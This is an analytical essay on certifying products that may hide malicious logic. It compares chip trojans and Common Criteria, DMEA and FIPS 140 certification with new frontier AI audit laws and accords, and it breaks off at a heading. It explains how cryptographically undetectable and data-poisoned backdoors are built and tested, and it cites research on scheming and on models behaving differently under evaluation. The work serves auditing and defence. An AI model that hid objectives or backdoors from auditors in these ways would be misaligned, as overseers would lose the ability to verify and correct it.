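# Certifying systems that may hide undetectable malicious logic: hardware and cryptography precedents for frontier AI audits

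## Hardware trojans, security certificates and frontier AI audits

A security certificate is a signed statement by an independent body that a product, or the company that makes it, meets a published set of requirements. Governments have run certification programmes for chips, software and cryptographic products for decades, and ministries, armies and banks rely on them when buying. No laboratory has found a way to rule out hidden malicious logic by examining a complex finished product. Certifiers instead vet manufacturers, check records, test samples and limit what a compromised part could do. Auditors of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, now face a similar problem, because a model can also have behaviour that its examiners never see.

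### A trojan in a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's design or manufacture that usually stays dormant until some condition occurs. Engineers call this condition the trigger and the hidden logic's effect the payload.

A processor can reserve part of its memory for the operating system. Whenever a program tries to read that memory, a circuit checks the program's privilege level and outputs a single bit, 1 to allow the access or 0 to refuse it. Someone could add about a hundred logic gates that compare a 64-bit register with one secret number, and one more gate that forces the bit to 1 when the two match. The match is called the trigger, and the forced permission is called the payload. Any program that loads the secret number could then read the operating system's memory, including passwords and keys. With any other number in the register, the chip would behave as specified.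 A tester who fed the register a billion random numbers per second would wait about 585 years, on average, for a match.

That example is a toy, but researchers have built working versions of the same idea. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, gave Ibex, a small processor core, a backdoor that raises a program's privileges. They swapped standard cells, the ready-made logic blocks engineers use to build a chip, for others that look the same in the electron-microscope images they studied. Unlike a software flaw, a flaw in a chip's transistors can't be patched after release.

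Such a change is possible because the industry divides its work among many firms. Most companies that design chips no longer own a state-of-the-art factory. They buy some circuit blocks from other firms, assemble the design with commercial software, and send a layout file to a foundry, which manufactures chips for many customers. Mask makers, packaging firms, test houses and distributors handle the product before it reaches a buyer. Dorschel and colleagues list several people who could tamper along the way: an interceptor who alters the layout file in transit, an intruder in the foundry's submission portal, or a foundry employee with access to intermediate files. Any one of them could swap cells without an accomplice, because the normal production line will turn the altered file into chips. Dorschel and colleagues deliberately keep the list short by assuming that the design was clean when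 it left the design house, which excludes disloyal designers, subverted design software and malicious circuit blocks from other firms.

### What the certifiers sign

The US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, vets the companies in this chain. Its Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) accredits suppliers for each stage, including design, mask making, fabrication, packaging, testing and brokering. An accredited chip manufacturer is called a trusted foundry. A departmental instruction requires applicable military systems to get their custom-made chips from accredited suppliers. DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program* page defines "trusted" as a confidence gained by "assessing the integrity of the people and processes" that design, make and distribute critical parts. A trusted source has to maintain a chain of custody and prevent tampering, whether intentional or not. The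 accreditation covers the company and its procedures, not any particular chip.

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, from smart cards to operating systems. The current edition, Common Criteria (2022), first appeared as ISO/IEC 15408, and the countries that recognise one another's certificates then published it as their own. A vendor first writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should withstand and the security functions it claims to have. A licensed laboratory then examines the product against that document, often at a depth that corresponds to one of seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs). A national certification body, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. In doing so, it attests that one version of the product, in one configuration,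 met the claims in its security target at the stated level of evidence. The 2022 edition also formalises "exact conformance", under which an evaluation may not go beyond the scope of those claims, which seems to leave a laboratory little room to look for undeclared functions.

US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive data rely on a narrower scheme, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security run it jointly. A cryptographic module is the chip, circuit board or software library that encrypts data and holds the keys. An accredited laboratory tests the module against a published standard, FIPS 140, and the two agencies review the laboratory's report before they issue a certificate. The certificate records that, in testing, a named version of the module conformed to the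 standard when running in a listed configuration.

None of these bodies claims that a product is free of hidden malicious logic. A product containing the 64-bit trigger could carry all three kinds of approval without any signatory making a false statement, because the supplier did pass its assessment and the laboratories did obtain the results they reported.

### Hidden behaviour in a model

An AI model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A frontier model has a vast number of them, and no person chose their values. A chip differs in that engineers drew up a design for it that others can read. The vocabulary of hidden logic still applies fairly well to models.

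A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model or product that appears on inputs its planter can recognise or produce. For example, a backdoored model might write sound code except when a request contains a certain phrase, and then insert a security hole. The phrase is the trigger and the hole is the payload. A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without disclosing it, whether someone planted it or it arose in training. It need not have a known trigger. The model may act on the objective whenever circumstances favour it, and even the people who trained the model may find those circumstances hard to describe in advance.

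An auditor's access partly determines how much of this they could notice. With black-box access, the auditor sees only inputs and outputs, like a chip tester working through the pins. White-box access adds the internals, which for a model are its weights and the intermediate calculations they produce. Even white-box access doesn't show the data and decisions that produced the weights, so an auditor has to ask for training records separately.

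Hidden behaviour can enter a model in three ways, and they put the auditor in quite different positions.

Someone may plant malicious logic without the developer's knowledge. An outsider could add poisoned examples to the text a company gathers for training, or an employee could tamper with a training run or replace the weights after the tests. This is the same kind of attack as the foundry employee's. The developer is the victim, so it has strong reason to open its logs and help with the search.

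The developer itself may plant the malicious logic, for its own purposes or on a government's orders. The hardware equivalent is a dishonest design house, a case that Dorschel and colleagues exclude by assumption. The auditor then depends on a developer that wants the search to fail for documents, interviews and perhaps the copy of the model being examined.

A hidden objective may also arise from training without anyone intending it. Training reinforces outputs that score well, and a model can score well for reasons its developers did not have in mind. The evaluation company Apollo Research studies an acute form of this called scheming, which its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers did not intend. The company demonstrated in 2024, as the paper notes, that frontier models were capable of this in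 controlled settings. The developer's records will not mention such an objective, even if they are complete and the developer is honest, because no one put it there. The auditor also has no golden reference (a design or sample known to be clean) to compare the model with. Hardware offers no close parallel. Accidental flaws in chips do not change when a tester is present, whereas joint work by Apollo and OpenAI, cited in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour.

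Developers who want to argue that a model is acceptable in spite of all this can write a safety case: a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Apollo Research proposes four claims that such a case should contain about subversion, by which it means a model's attempts to undermine the alignment or control of itself or its successors:

- training did not give the model an incentive to subvert;
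- strong evaluations and adversarial testing suggest that it has no propensity to do so;
- it never attempted subversion while the company used it internally;
- monitors would detect subversive reasoning if it occurred.

The claim about propensity is carefully worded, saying that tests "suggest" a conclusion about the model. The other claims rest on the model's history and the monitoring around it.

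### Audits that the law and the companies now promise

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information. Their proposal covers the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and grades audits on four AI assurance levels (AALs). They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. When the paper appeared in January 2026, no US state required such an audit.

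On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. California and New York already required the largest developers to publish safety information and report incidents, but only Illinois also required an independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The requirement applies to "large frontier developers", which are companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that had, with their affiliates, over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must commission an audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. The penalty for failing to do so is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each one after that.

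The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to state whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report to certify those results. The report does not have to include an opinion on whether a model is free of hidden behaviour.

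Legislators did consider such behaviour, though. They count it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to elicit it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The published framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders, and how it manages the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. The required topics therefore include two of the three sources of such behaviour, unauthorised planting and training that goes wrong. They do not include planting by the developer itself, for which the nearest provision is a general ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

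The Act's rule on access is similarly open-ended. The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, and the Act's only example is the unredacted text of documents that the developer publishes. The Act leaves auditors and developers to settle whether the model's weights count as necessary. The developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict note-taking. It may not make payment depend on the audit's results, and neither party may hold a financial interest in the other. Who will do the audits is also unclear. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) complain in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes a profession that does not exist.

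A voluntary promise will take effect sooner. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

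On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The September and December wordings differ slightly. An auditor can assess whether controls work by testing them, while monitoring model safety comes closer to judging the model. Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

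OpenAI had already announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. Apollo Research says its part is to place six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models attempt subversion during training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds that plausible, but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme falls short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the access that employees have.

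By early December the two sides were disputing the scope in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology site, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, said this mischaracterised the initial access the company intended to give and that discussions were continuing.

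## Working out what kind of undetectability the auditor faces

Writers on backdoors use the word "undetectable" in three senses, and each sense calls for a different response from an auditor.

A backdoor is undetectable in practice if finding it with present tools would take more resources than anyone has. For example, a single tester would need centuries to hit the 64-bit trigger in the toy processor. A million testers working in parallel would need about five hours, and an engineer who could read the circuit diagram would not have to guess. This kind of undetectability lasts until someone builds a better tool or runs a longer search.

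A backdoor is computationally undetectable if no efficient algorithm can find it, including algorithms that nobody has invented yet, so a larger audit budget makes almost no difference. Proofs that a backdoor is undetectable in this sense assume that some mathematical problem is hard. These assumptions are unproven, but cryptographers have tried for years to break them, and banks and governments trust similar ones to protect their data.

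A backdoor is statistically undetectable if backdoored models follow almost the same probability distribution as clean ones. Even unlimited computing power would then help an auditor little, because the weights carry almost no information about whether anyone planted a backdoor.

Cryptographers define the computational sense through a guessing game. Someone draws a model either from a population of clean models, P, or from a population of backdoored ones, Q. The auditor runs an algorithm A on the model, and A outputs 1 to mean "backdoored". Both populations depend on a number n, the security parameter, which sets the length of the planter's secret. P and Q are computationally indistinguishable if every randomised algorithm A whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n satisfies

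|Pr[A(P<sub>n</sub>) = 1] − Pr[A(Q<sub>n</sub>) = 1]| ≤ n<sup>−ω(1)</sup>

where A(P<sub>n</sub>) is A's output on a model drawn from P<sub>n</sub>. The left-hand side is A's advantage, the difference between how often it raises an alarm on the two populations. With an advantage of 0.1, an auditor would classify 55% of models correctly if half of them were backdoored. The right-hand side stands for a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n<sup>2</sup> or any other fixed power of 1/n.

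The statistical sense of undetectability sets no limit on a test's running time. The best advantage any test could achieve in telling the two populations apart is their total variation distance.

This definition concerns what happens as n grows, and it sets no minimum size for a real model. It also compares a population of backdoored models with a population produced by some honest training procedure. A backdoor is undetectable only relative to that procedure, so anyone who claims undetectability has to name it.

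### The theorems of 2022

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it tell any customer how to change a few digits of an application so that the model approves it.

The result for black-box access uses digital signatures. The owner of a signature scheme has a secret key for signing messages and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check signatures. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature. A planter can build a signature check into a model, so that the model treats part of each input as a possible signature on the rest. The model behaves normally unless the signature is valid, in which case it gives the output the planter wants.

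Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if unforgeable signature schemes exist, a planter can add a backdoor triggered by validly signed inputs to the model produced by any training procedure, and no efficient auditor who only submits queries can distinguish the result from the original model. To see a difference, the auditor would have to forge a valid signature. For the same reason, someone who has seen the backdoor used many times still can't use it on a new input.

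The theorem covers only models that output a class or a number, but the argument does not depend on the form of the output, and a chatbot's prompt has plenty of room for a signature. So no amount of black-box testing can rule out a planted backdoor if the planter could build whatever they liked into the model.

The guarantee does not cover white-box access. An auditor who reads the weights may well notice the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. Even so, the auditor could not feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor, so they would suspect the component without having a working example of the attack.

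The proof of undetectability against white-box access applies to much simpler models, built with a 2007 method called random Fourier features. The method produces a network with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs, with weights drawn at random from a normal distribution. Training leaves those weights unchanged and adjusts only the final layer, which combines the cosines into a yes or a no.

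The planter draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, which has a periodic pattern along one secret direction, and does everything else honestly, on the client's own data. Adding the secret key to an input flips the sign of practically every cosine, which reverses the model's answer. Telling the patterned weights from ordinary ones is a version of the continuous learning with errors (CLWE) problem. CLWE is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids, called lattices. Those problems also underlie encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

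The white-box theorem holds for any distribution of data. No efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean one, even given all the weights and the training data, unless quantum computers can efficiently solve both of two standard lattice problems. The proof also requires the trained model not to be too close to undecided on any valid input. A shorter argument covers another one-layer network, built from random ReLU units, and relies on the assumption that it is hard to find a planted group of mutually connected points in a large random graph.

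Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard assumptions. For white-box auditors, this conclusion goes further than their proofs, which cover two kinds of shallow network with untrained random weights. The Fourier-feature backdoor also gives its planter little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work better than the planter's own.

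### How far the 2026 results go

Several groups have since tried to extend such results to the networks that people actually use. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) prove a white-box result for pre-trained image classifiers and test it on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) and a small vision transformer. The backdoor is a faint secret signal, hidden by random noise, along a sparse direction, meaning one that involves only a few coordinates. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve sparse PCA, the problem of detecting slightly raised variance along an unknown sparse direction.

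On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the trigger worked at least 93% of the time on all three networks. Three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12 across nine combinations of network and dataset, where 0 is random guessing. The backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a careful buyer might notice a loss near the top of that range.

The main difficulty is what the proof counts as a clean model. Choudhary and colleagues compare the backdoored classifier with the original classifier plus random noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the noisy weights no longer follow a naturally occurring distribution. This matters in practice because an auditor who had the original weights could see at once that someone had changed them, though not whether the change was only noise. The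 sparse PCA assumption is also weaker than the cryptographic definition, since it requires the auditor's advantage to shrink towards zero but not at any particular speed.

Eggen and colleagues build a backdoor from features a network has already learned. A network that can tell cats from dogs, for instance, has an internal direction that separates the two. An attacker can strengthen that direction so that a trigger pushes images of one class into the other. The researchers argue that every trained network contains usable directions, so an attacker only has to find them. They tested the attack on ResNet18 and a vision transformer, and none of five defences neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no auditor could tell the altered weights from naturally learned ones.

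Bogdanov and colleagues prove undetectability in the statistical sense, and for networks of many layers. Their theorem sets three conditions:

- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n input values into m numbers and stays unchanged throughout training;
- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Under these conditions, the total variation distance between backdoored and honest models is at most about √(m/n), leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors. This bound is small when the first layer compresses heavily, but it is not negligible in the cryptographic sense, and an efficient test achieves roughly this advantage. Limiting every possible auditor to an advantage of about 0.01 would require a first layer that compresses its input about 10,000-fold. The researchers' demonstration used pictures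 of clothing and a first layer that reduces 784 pixels to 256 numbers. In that case √(m/n) is about 0.57, so the bound guarantees very little, and the researchers leave the exact distance for such cases to future work.

This planter can also do less than the loan fraudster. For any input, the key yields a different input to which the network gives almost the same output. This could help to get an altered image past a matching system, but it doesn't let the planter choose the output. Honest networks of the same type contain such pairs too, but under standard assumptions about lattices, nobody can find them efficiently without the key. A backdoor can therefore go undetected even by a computer with unlimited power, because the planter's advantage lies mostly in what they know, and that knowledge leaves almost no trace in the weights.

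In September, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues tested whether the 2022 construction works in ordinary code in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026). They built it with standard Python libraries for inputs of up to 128 values and networks of 600 to 2,400 random features. In their main example, the true key changed 87% of the model's answers and a random key changed 49%, as chance would give. After they adjusted one parameter, the true key changed more than 99%. The backdoored model's accuracy on ordinary inputs was 0.688, against 0.684 for a clean model.

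None of six statistical tests found a difference between the backdoored and clean models. Collins and colleagues also found no difference when they ran the tests on pairs of clean models, which suggests that the tests don't raise false alarms, but not that they would detect a real backdoor. They acknowledge that nobody has shown the underlying problem to be hard at these sizes, and that they did not try an auditor who adapts each query to earlier answers. Their work is therefore better evidence that the backdoor is easy to build than that it is hard to find. They also point out that the backdoor's owner adds the same secret to every input, so stored logs might expose a pattern that the weights do not.

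None of the white-box theorems covers a large language model that a company has trained in the usual way. Bogdanov and colleagues describe a 2024 method for hiding backdoors in a class of language models by obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that it still runs but reveals nothing useful about how it works. The method is far from practical, and even the honest models in its proof have to contain scrambled circuits. In the same year, another group wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformer language models. According to Eggen and colleagues, no efficient adversary can elicit that backdoor, but the tampering is not fully undetectable to someone who reads the weights.

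### Backdoors that enter through the data

All the planters discussed so far could choose the random numbers behind a model or edit its weights. Many real attackers could do neither. Someone who posts poisoned text online, or works for a firm that labels data, can influence a model only through its training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) shows that this planter cannot get the same cryptographic protection.

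Kaneko uses the term "verifier", or V, for the rule that decides whether an input is a trigger. A backdoor counts as poisoning-based if V affects training only through the labels, by determining which training inputs the attacker pairs with the malicious response. The network's design, starting weights and random numbers must not depend on V. The training inputs must also come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the attacker later wants the backdoor to work.

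The central lemma is short. Let S be the attacker's sample of m labelled examples, and let Train(S) be the model that results. Suppose the backdoor works, in that it fails to fire on a fraction ε<sub>1</sub> of triggers and fires wrongly on a fraction ε<sub>0</sub> of other inputs. Let B be a simple check of whether a model has given the malicious response. Now define

h<sub>S</sub>(x) = B(Train(S), x)

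This function classifies inputs as triggers or non-triggers and is wrong on at most max(ε<sub>0</sub>, ε<sub>1</sub>) of them. Training plus the check is therefore an algorithm that learns V from m examples. The labels are the only secret it uses, so a defender with m labelled examples of their own can run it and recover V about as accurately as the attacker installed it.

Poisoning can install V only if an efficient algorithm can learn V, because a successful installation would itself be such an algorithm. The defender can then reconstruct V with no more examples than the attacker used. A secret key does not help the attacker. A white-box defender can read a key in the prompt, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies again.

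Kaneko tested this on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. The attacker fine-tuned a model to answer every trigger with one fixed hostile sentence. The defender fine-tuned another copy of the same base model to answer yes or no to whether an input was a trigger. Two of the rules for what counted as a trigger applied to sequences of 16 numbers. The easy rule depended on the number at one secret position, and the hard rule on a secret weighted sum of all 16. Three more rules came from published attacks on text. The table gives accuracy on new inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Chance is 0.5, and ranges cover the four models.

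| Trigger rule | Backdoored model follows the rule | Defender recovers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Secret weighted sum of all positions | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |
| Sentence structure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Writing style | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Pattern of word choice | 0.90 | 0.88 |

With the weighted sum, the backdoored models still got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right, but they had memorised the examples without learning the rule. A sum over 16 numbers is too small to be secure by cryptographic standards, so Kaneko relies instead on the known failure of ordinary training methods to learn rules of this form. The experiment illustrates the hard half of the dichotomy for the learning method that attackers use in practice, and the general claim depends on the proof.

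Another experiment shows that the defender's main difficulty is working without labels. An input was a trigger if it contained every string in a secret set of one to ten. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker. Kaneko then removed the labels and had the defender use an existing tool that searches a backdoored model for likely trigger strings. The defender needed no extra examples for one or two strings, and roughly three times as many for three to eight. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy within 10,000 examples.

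Kaneko's theorem assumes a defender who already has a representative set of inputs labelled as triggers or non-triggers, perhaps from an incident or a successful attack by a testing team. An auditor usually starts without any such labels. The theorem also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, and Kaneko says that detecting whether a backdoor exists is a different problem. The result is therefore most useful to an investigator who knows that something is wrong, and much less useful to an auditor who has a model and no particular suspicion.

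Cost is a further obstacle because, in the proof, the defender repeats the attacker's training. That is cheap if the poison went into a small fine-tuning set. If it went into a frontier model's main training run, hardly anyone could afford to repeat the run, even though the procedure counts as efficient in theory. Reconstruction may also add little, since a defender who knows what the payload looks like can already test any given input by running the model on it.

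### Which channels could a planter reach?

Kaneko sorts earlier backdoors by how the secret entered the model. Every known backdoor with cryptographic protection used a channel other than the labels, such as the random numbers in training or direct changes to the weights. The lemma also doesn't cover training inputs that an attacker has optimised against a secret key, although no known poisoning attack has gained cryptographic hardness that way.

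An auditor therefore needs to know who could have altered each part of the training process, which they can't learn from the weights alone. Suppose two auditors scan the same model with the same tool and find nothing. One has reliable records showing that outsiders chose the random seeds, that the reviewed code ran unchanged, and that the run produced the weights under audit. If attackers could have altered only the labels, this auditor can rule out the cryptographic backdoors. As far as anyone knows, any remaining backdoor is hidden at most in the practical sense, and a better search has a fair chance of finding it, though no theorem guarantees that it will. The other auditor has no records. For all they know, the model contains a backdoor that no scan could reveal, so their clean result should reassure them less.

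The records have to cover details that an auditor might easily overlook, such as how the random numbers were drawn. A developer could prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still have planted the Fourier-feature backdoor, because that attack tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply these numbers, that several parties could generate them jointly, or that the trainer could prove it had drawn them properly. They add that such checks suit a client who rents computing power and specifies the algorithm. A provider that also designs the training method, as every frontier developer does, is considerably harder to check.

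The kind of undetectability thus depends partly on who the suspect is. A contractor who labels data can use only the channel that Kaneko analyses. An engineer who can replace the final weights has more options, but the developer's records may expose the replacement. A dishonest developer controls every channel and the records. The theorems about undetectable backdoors are most worrying in this case, where evidence about training is also least trustworthy. This is one reason some researchers look for ways to remove a backdoor without detecting it first.

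### Objectives that nobody planted

None of these theorems applies directly to a hidden objective that arose in training. The definition of an undetectable backdoor compares two procedures, an honest one and a malicious one that also outputs a key. If nobody planted anything, there is only the honest procedure, and a model with an unintended objective is itself honestly trained, so it makes no sense to ask whether an auditor can tell it from an honestly trained model. The auditor wants to distinguish honestly trained models that have the objective from those that don't, and no proof in this literature shows that to be infeasible.

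The proofs also depend on someone choosing a secret at random from a huge number of possibilities, and nobody does this for an emergent objective in ordinary training. Kaneko's argument implies that learning from labels cannot install a rule that is too hard to learn, but the lemma assumes a fixed rule and a set of examples labelled by it. It therefore does not cover an objective that nobody intended, for which no such labels exist and the auditor may not know what behaviour to look for.

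Two of the 2026 results come close to the unplanted case. Bogdanov and colleagues show that honestly trained networks of their type contain pairs of colliding inputs that nobody can feasibly find, so a network can have a hidden property without anyone having planted it. Eggen and colleagues argue that exploitable directions arise naturally in training. But both results concern weaknesses that an attacker might use, and neither involves a model that pursues a goal. A collision that nobody can feasibly find is also unlikely to do harm by accident, whereas an objective matters only if the model acts on it in circumstances that occur in practice.

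A capable model might conceivably hide its own objective, without a human planter, by acting on it only after seeing something that an auditor cannot forge, such as a message with a valid signature from a known organisation. Black-box tests would then fail for the same reason as in the 2022 theorem, because the auditor would have to forge the signature to trigger the behaviour. The theorem does not show that training would ever produce such a model, and its guarantee of undetectability does not cover an auditor who reads the weights. So far, then, whether an auditor can detect objectives that arise in training depends on how good the auditor's tools are, which only experiments can measure.

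## Stating the claim and choosing the level of evidence under the Common Criteria

Before a Common Criteria evaluation begins, the vendor decides how much of the product to submit. The submitted part, in a stated version and configuration, is the target of evaluation. It may be a complete smart card, or one locked-down configuration of an operating system that customers could set up in thousands of ways. Everything outside the target is the operational environment, which includes the building, the network, the administrators and sometimes the rest of the same product.

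The vendor then writes the security target. *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 1* (2022), from the standard's maintenance board (CCMB), prescribes the structure of the argument in this document. A security target starts with a security problem, made up of threats, the customer's own security rules and assumptions about the environment. It divides the solution between the product and the environment, and translates the product's share into functional requirements in a standardised language. It also lists the evidence that the laboratory has to examine. Every threat must lead to at least one objective, and every objective for the product to at least one requirement, so a reader can trace a threat such as eavesdropping to the encryption function that should stop it.

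Each requirement in the security target must also trace back to at least one objective. This rule applies only to the document, so the product's circuitry can still contain a planted trigger that corresponds to nothing in the security target.

Buyers who want to compare firewalls need the vendors to make similar claims. Government bodies and industry groups therefore write protection profiles, each of which sets out the security problem and requirements for one type of product. A vendor can base its security target on one of these profiles. In one typical case, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security certified an Infineon security controller called the M7893 B11. The certificate, BSI (2022), names a 2007 protection profile for security chips, gives the level of evidence as EAL6 with one addition, and lists version numbers for the chip's optional RSA and SHA-2 software. It does not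 cover other versions of the RSA software.

The United States no longer uses EALs. Its scheme evaluates every product in a category against the same profile, with nothing added or left out, according to *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former evaluator at an accredited US laboratory.

Assumptions set the limits of the claim. A vendor might assume that administrators are trained and mean no harm, that the device is kept in a locked room, or that nobody connects it to an untrusted network. The laboratory accepts these assumptions without testing them, although it may object to an unrealistic one. CCMB allows assumptions only about the product's environment, not about its behavior, which the evaluation exists to check.

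This rule protects buyers less than it seems to. When a vendor cannot get evidence about another company's component, the vendor assigns the component to the environment, and the security target states as an objective that it works as intended. A circuit block with a hidden trigger could pass through an evaluation unexamined this way. Patel describes a more ordinary case, in which a vendor leaves authentication to the customer's directory server. Each such decision may be reasonable, but enough of them leave little for the evaluation to cover.

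The laboratory also does not ask whether the vendor chose the right threats. CCMB treats the security problem as an axiom, and the standard does not cover how the vendor arrived at it. If a security target does not mention a dishonest foundry, a product can pass without anyone having considered one. The standard does list the deliberate insertion of malicious code as a source of vulnerabilities, alongside poor design and honest mistakes. Its remedies are testing, examination of design documents and checks on the security of the development site. It claims only that a product that passes is less likely to contain exploitable vulnerabilities.

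### Seven levels of evidence

The evaluation assurance level determines how far the laboratory takes those remedies. The table below follows CCMB's *Common Criteria for Information Technology Security Evaluation, Part 5* (2022), with the corrections in CCMB's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025). Each level builds on the one before it. The last column gives the attack potential the product must withstand.

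| Level | Main additions | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1, functionally tested | Independent tests against a specification, a check of the user guidance, a search for publicly known flaws | Basic |
| EAL2, structurally tested | A basic design description, the developer's own test results, secure delivery | Basic |
| EAL3, methodically tested and checked | A fuller design description, wider test coverage, security controls at the development site | Basic |
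| EAL4, methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A design broken down into modules, the implementation itself, well-defined development tools | Enhanced-basic |
| EAL5, semi-formally designed and tested | A semi-formal design description, well-structured internals | Moderate |
| EAL6, semi-formally verified design and tested | A formal model, a complete mapping between design and implementation, minimally complex internals, evidence that site security is sufficient | High |
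| EAL7, formally verified design and tested | A formal specification and high-level design, independent confirmation of all the developer's test results | High |

A laboratory can carry out an EAL1 evaluation without the developer's help. From EAL2 onwards, it needs design information and test results that only the developer has. From EAL3, it also checks how the developer protects the development site, which is the first measure aimed at insider tampering.

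EAL4 is the first level at which the evaluator sees the implementation, such as source code or a circuit description. The developer must provide it for all the security functions, but the evaluator analyzes only a subset of it. About a hundred extra gates, like those in the toy processor, could easily lie outside that subset. CCMB considers EAL4 the highest level a vendor can probably afford for an existing product line. For higher levels, developers usually have to plan for the evaluation from the start.

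The complete mapping at EAL6 requires each part of the implementation of the security functions to match something in the design description. This requirement should trouble a dishonest designer most, because a circuit that compares a register with a secret number would need an innocent explanation. However, the mapping ends at the design files, so it does not protect against someone who alters the chip later, at the foundry. The optional ALC_TDA requirements tie the finished product more closely to the reviewed files, but no EAL includes them.

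In the Common Criteria, a semi-formal description uses a restricted notation in which every expression has a defined meaning, as in a state diagram or a programming language. A formal description also has rules of inference, so people can prove things from it. At EAL6 and EAL7, the developer builds a formal model of the product's security functions and proves that the required properties hold in that model. The developer must then show that the product's specification preserves those properties, using at least a semi-formal demonstration at EAL6 and a formal proof at EAL7. CCMB adds that EAL7 currently suits only products whose security functions are tightly focused and can be formally analyzed in depth.

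A higher EAL does not always mean that the product withstood stronger attacks. EAL2 and EAL3 require the same vulnerability analysis, and so do EAL6 and EAL7. Vendors may add individual requirements to a level, which they usually advertise with a plus sign, but they may not remove any and still claim that level. A chip sold as EAL5+ may have undergone the vulnerability analysis required at EAL6, or the plus may only mean that the vendor has a procedure for handling bug reports.

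### Scoring an attack

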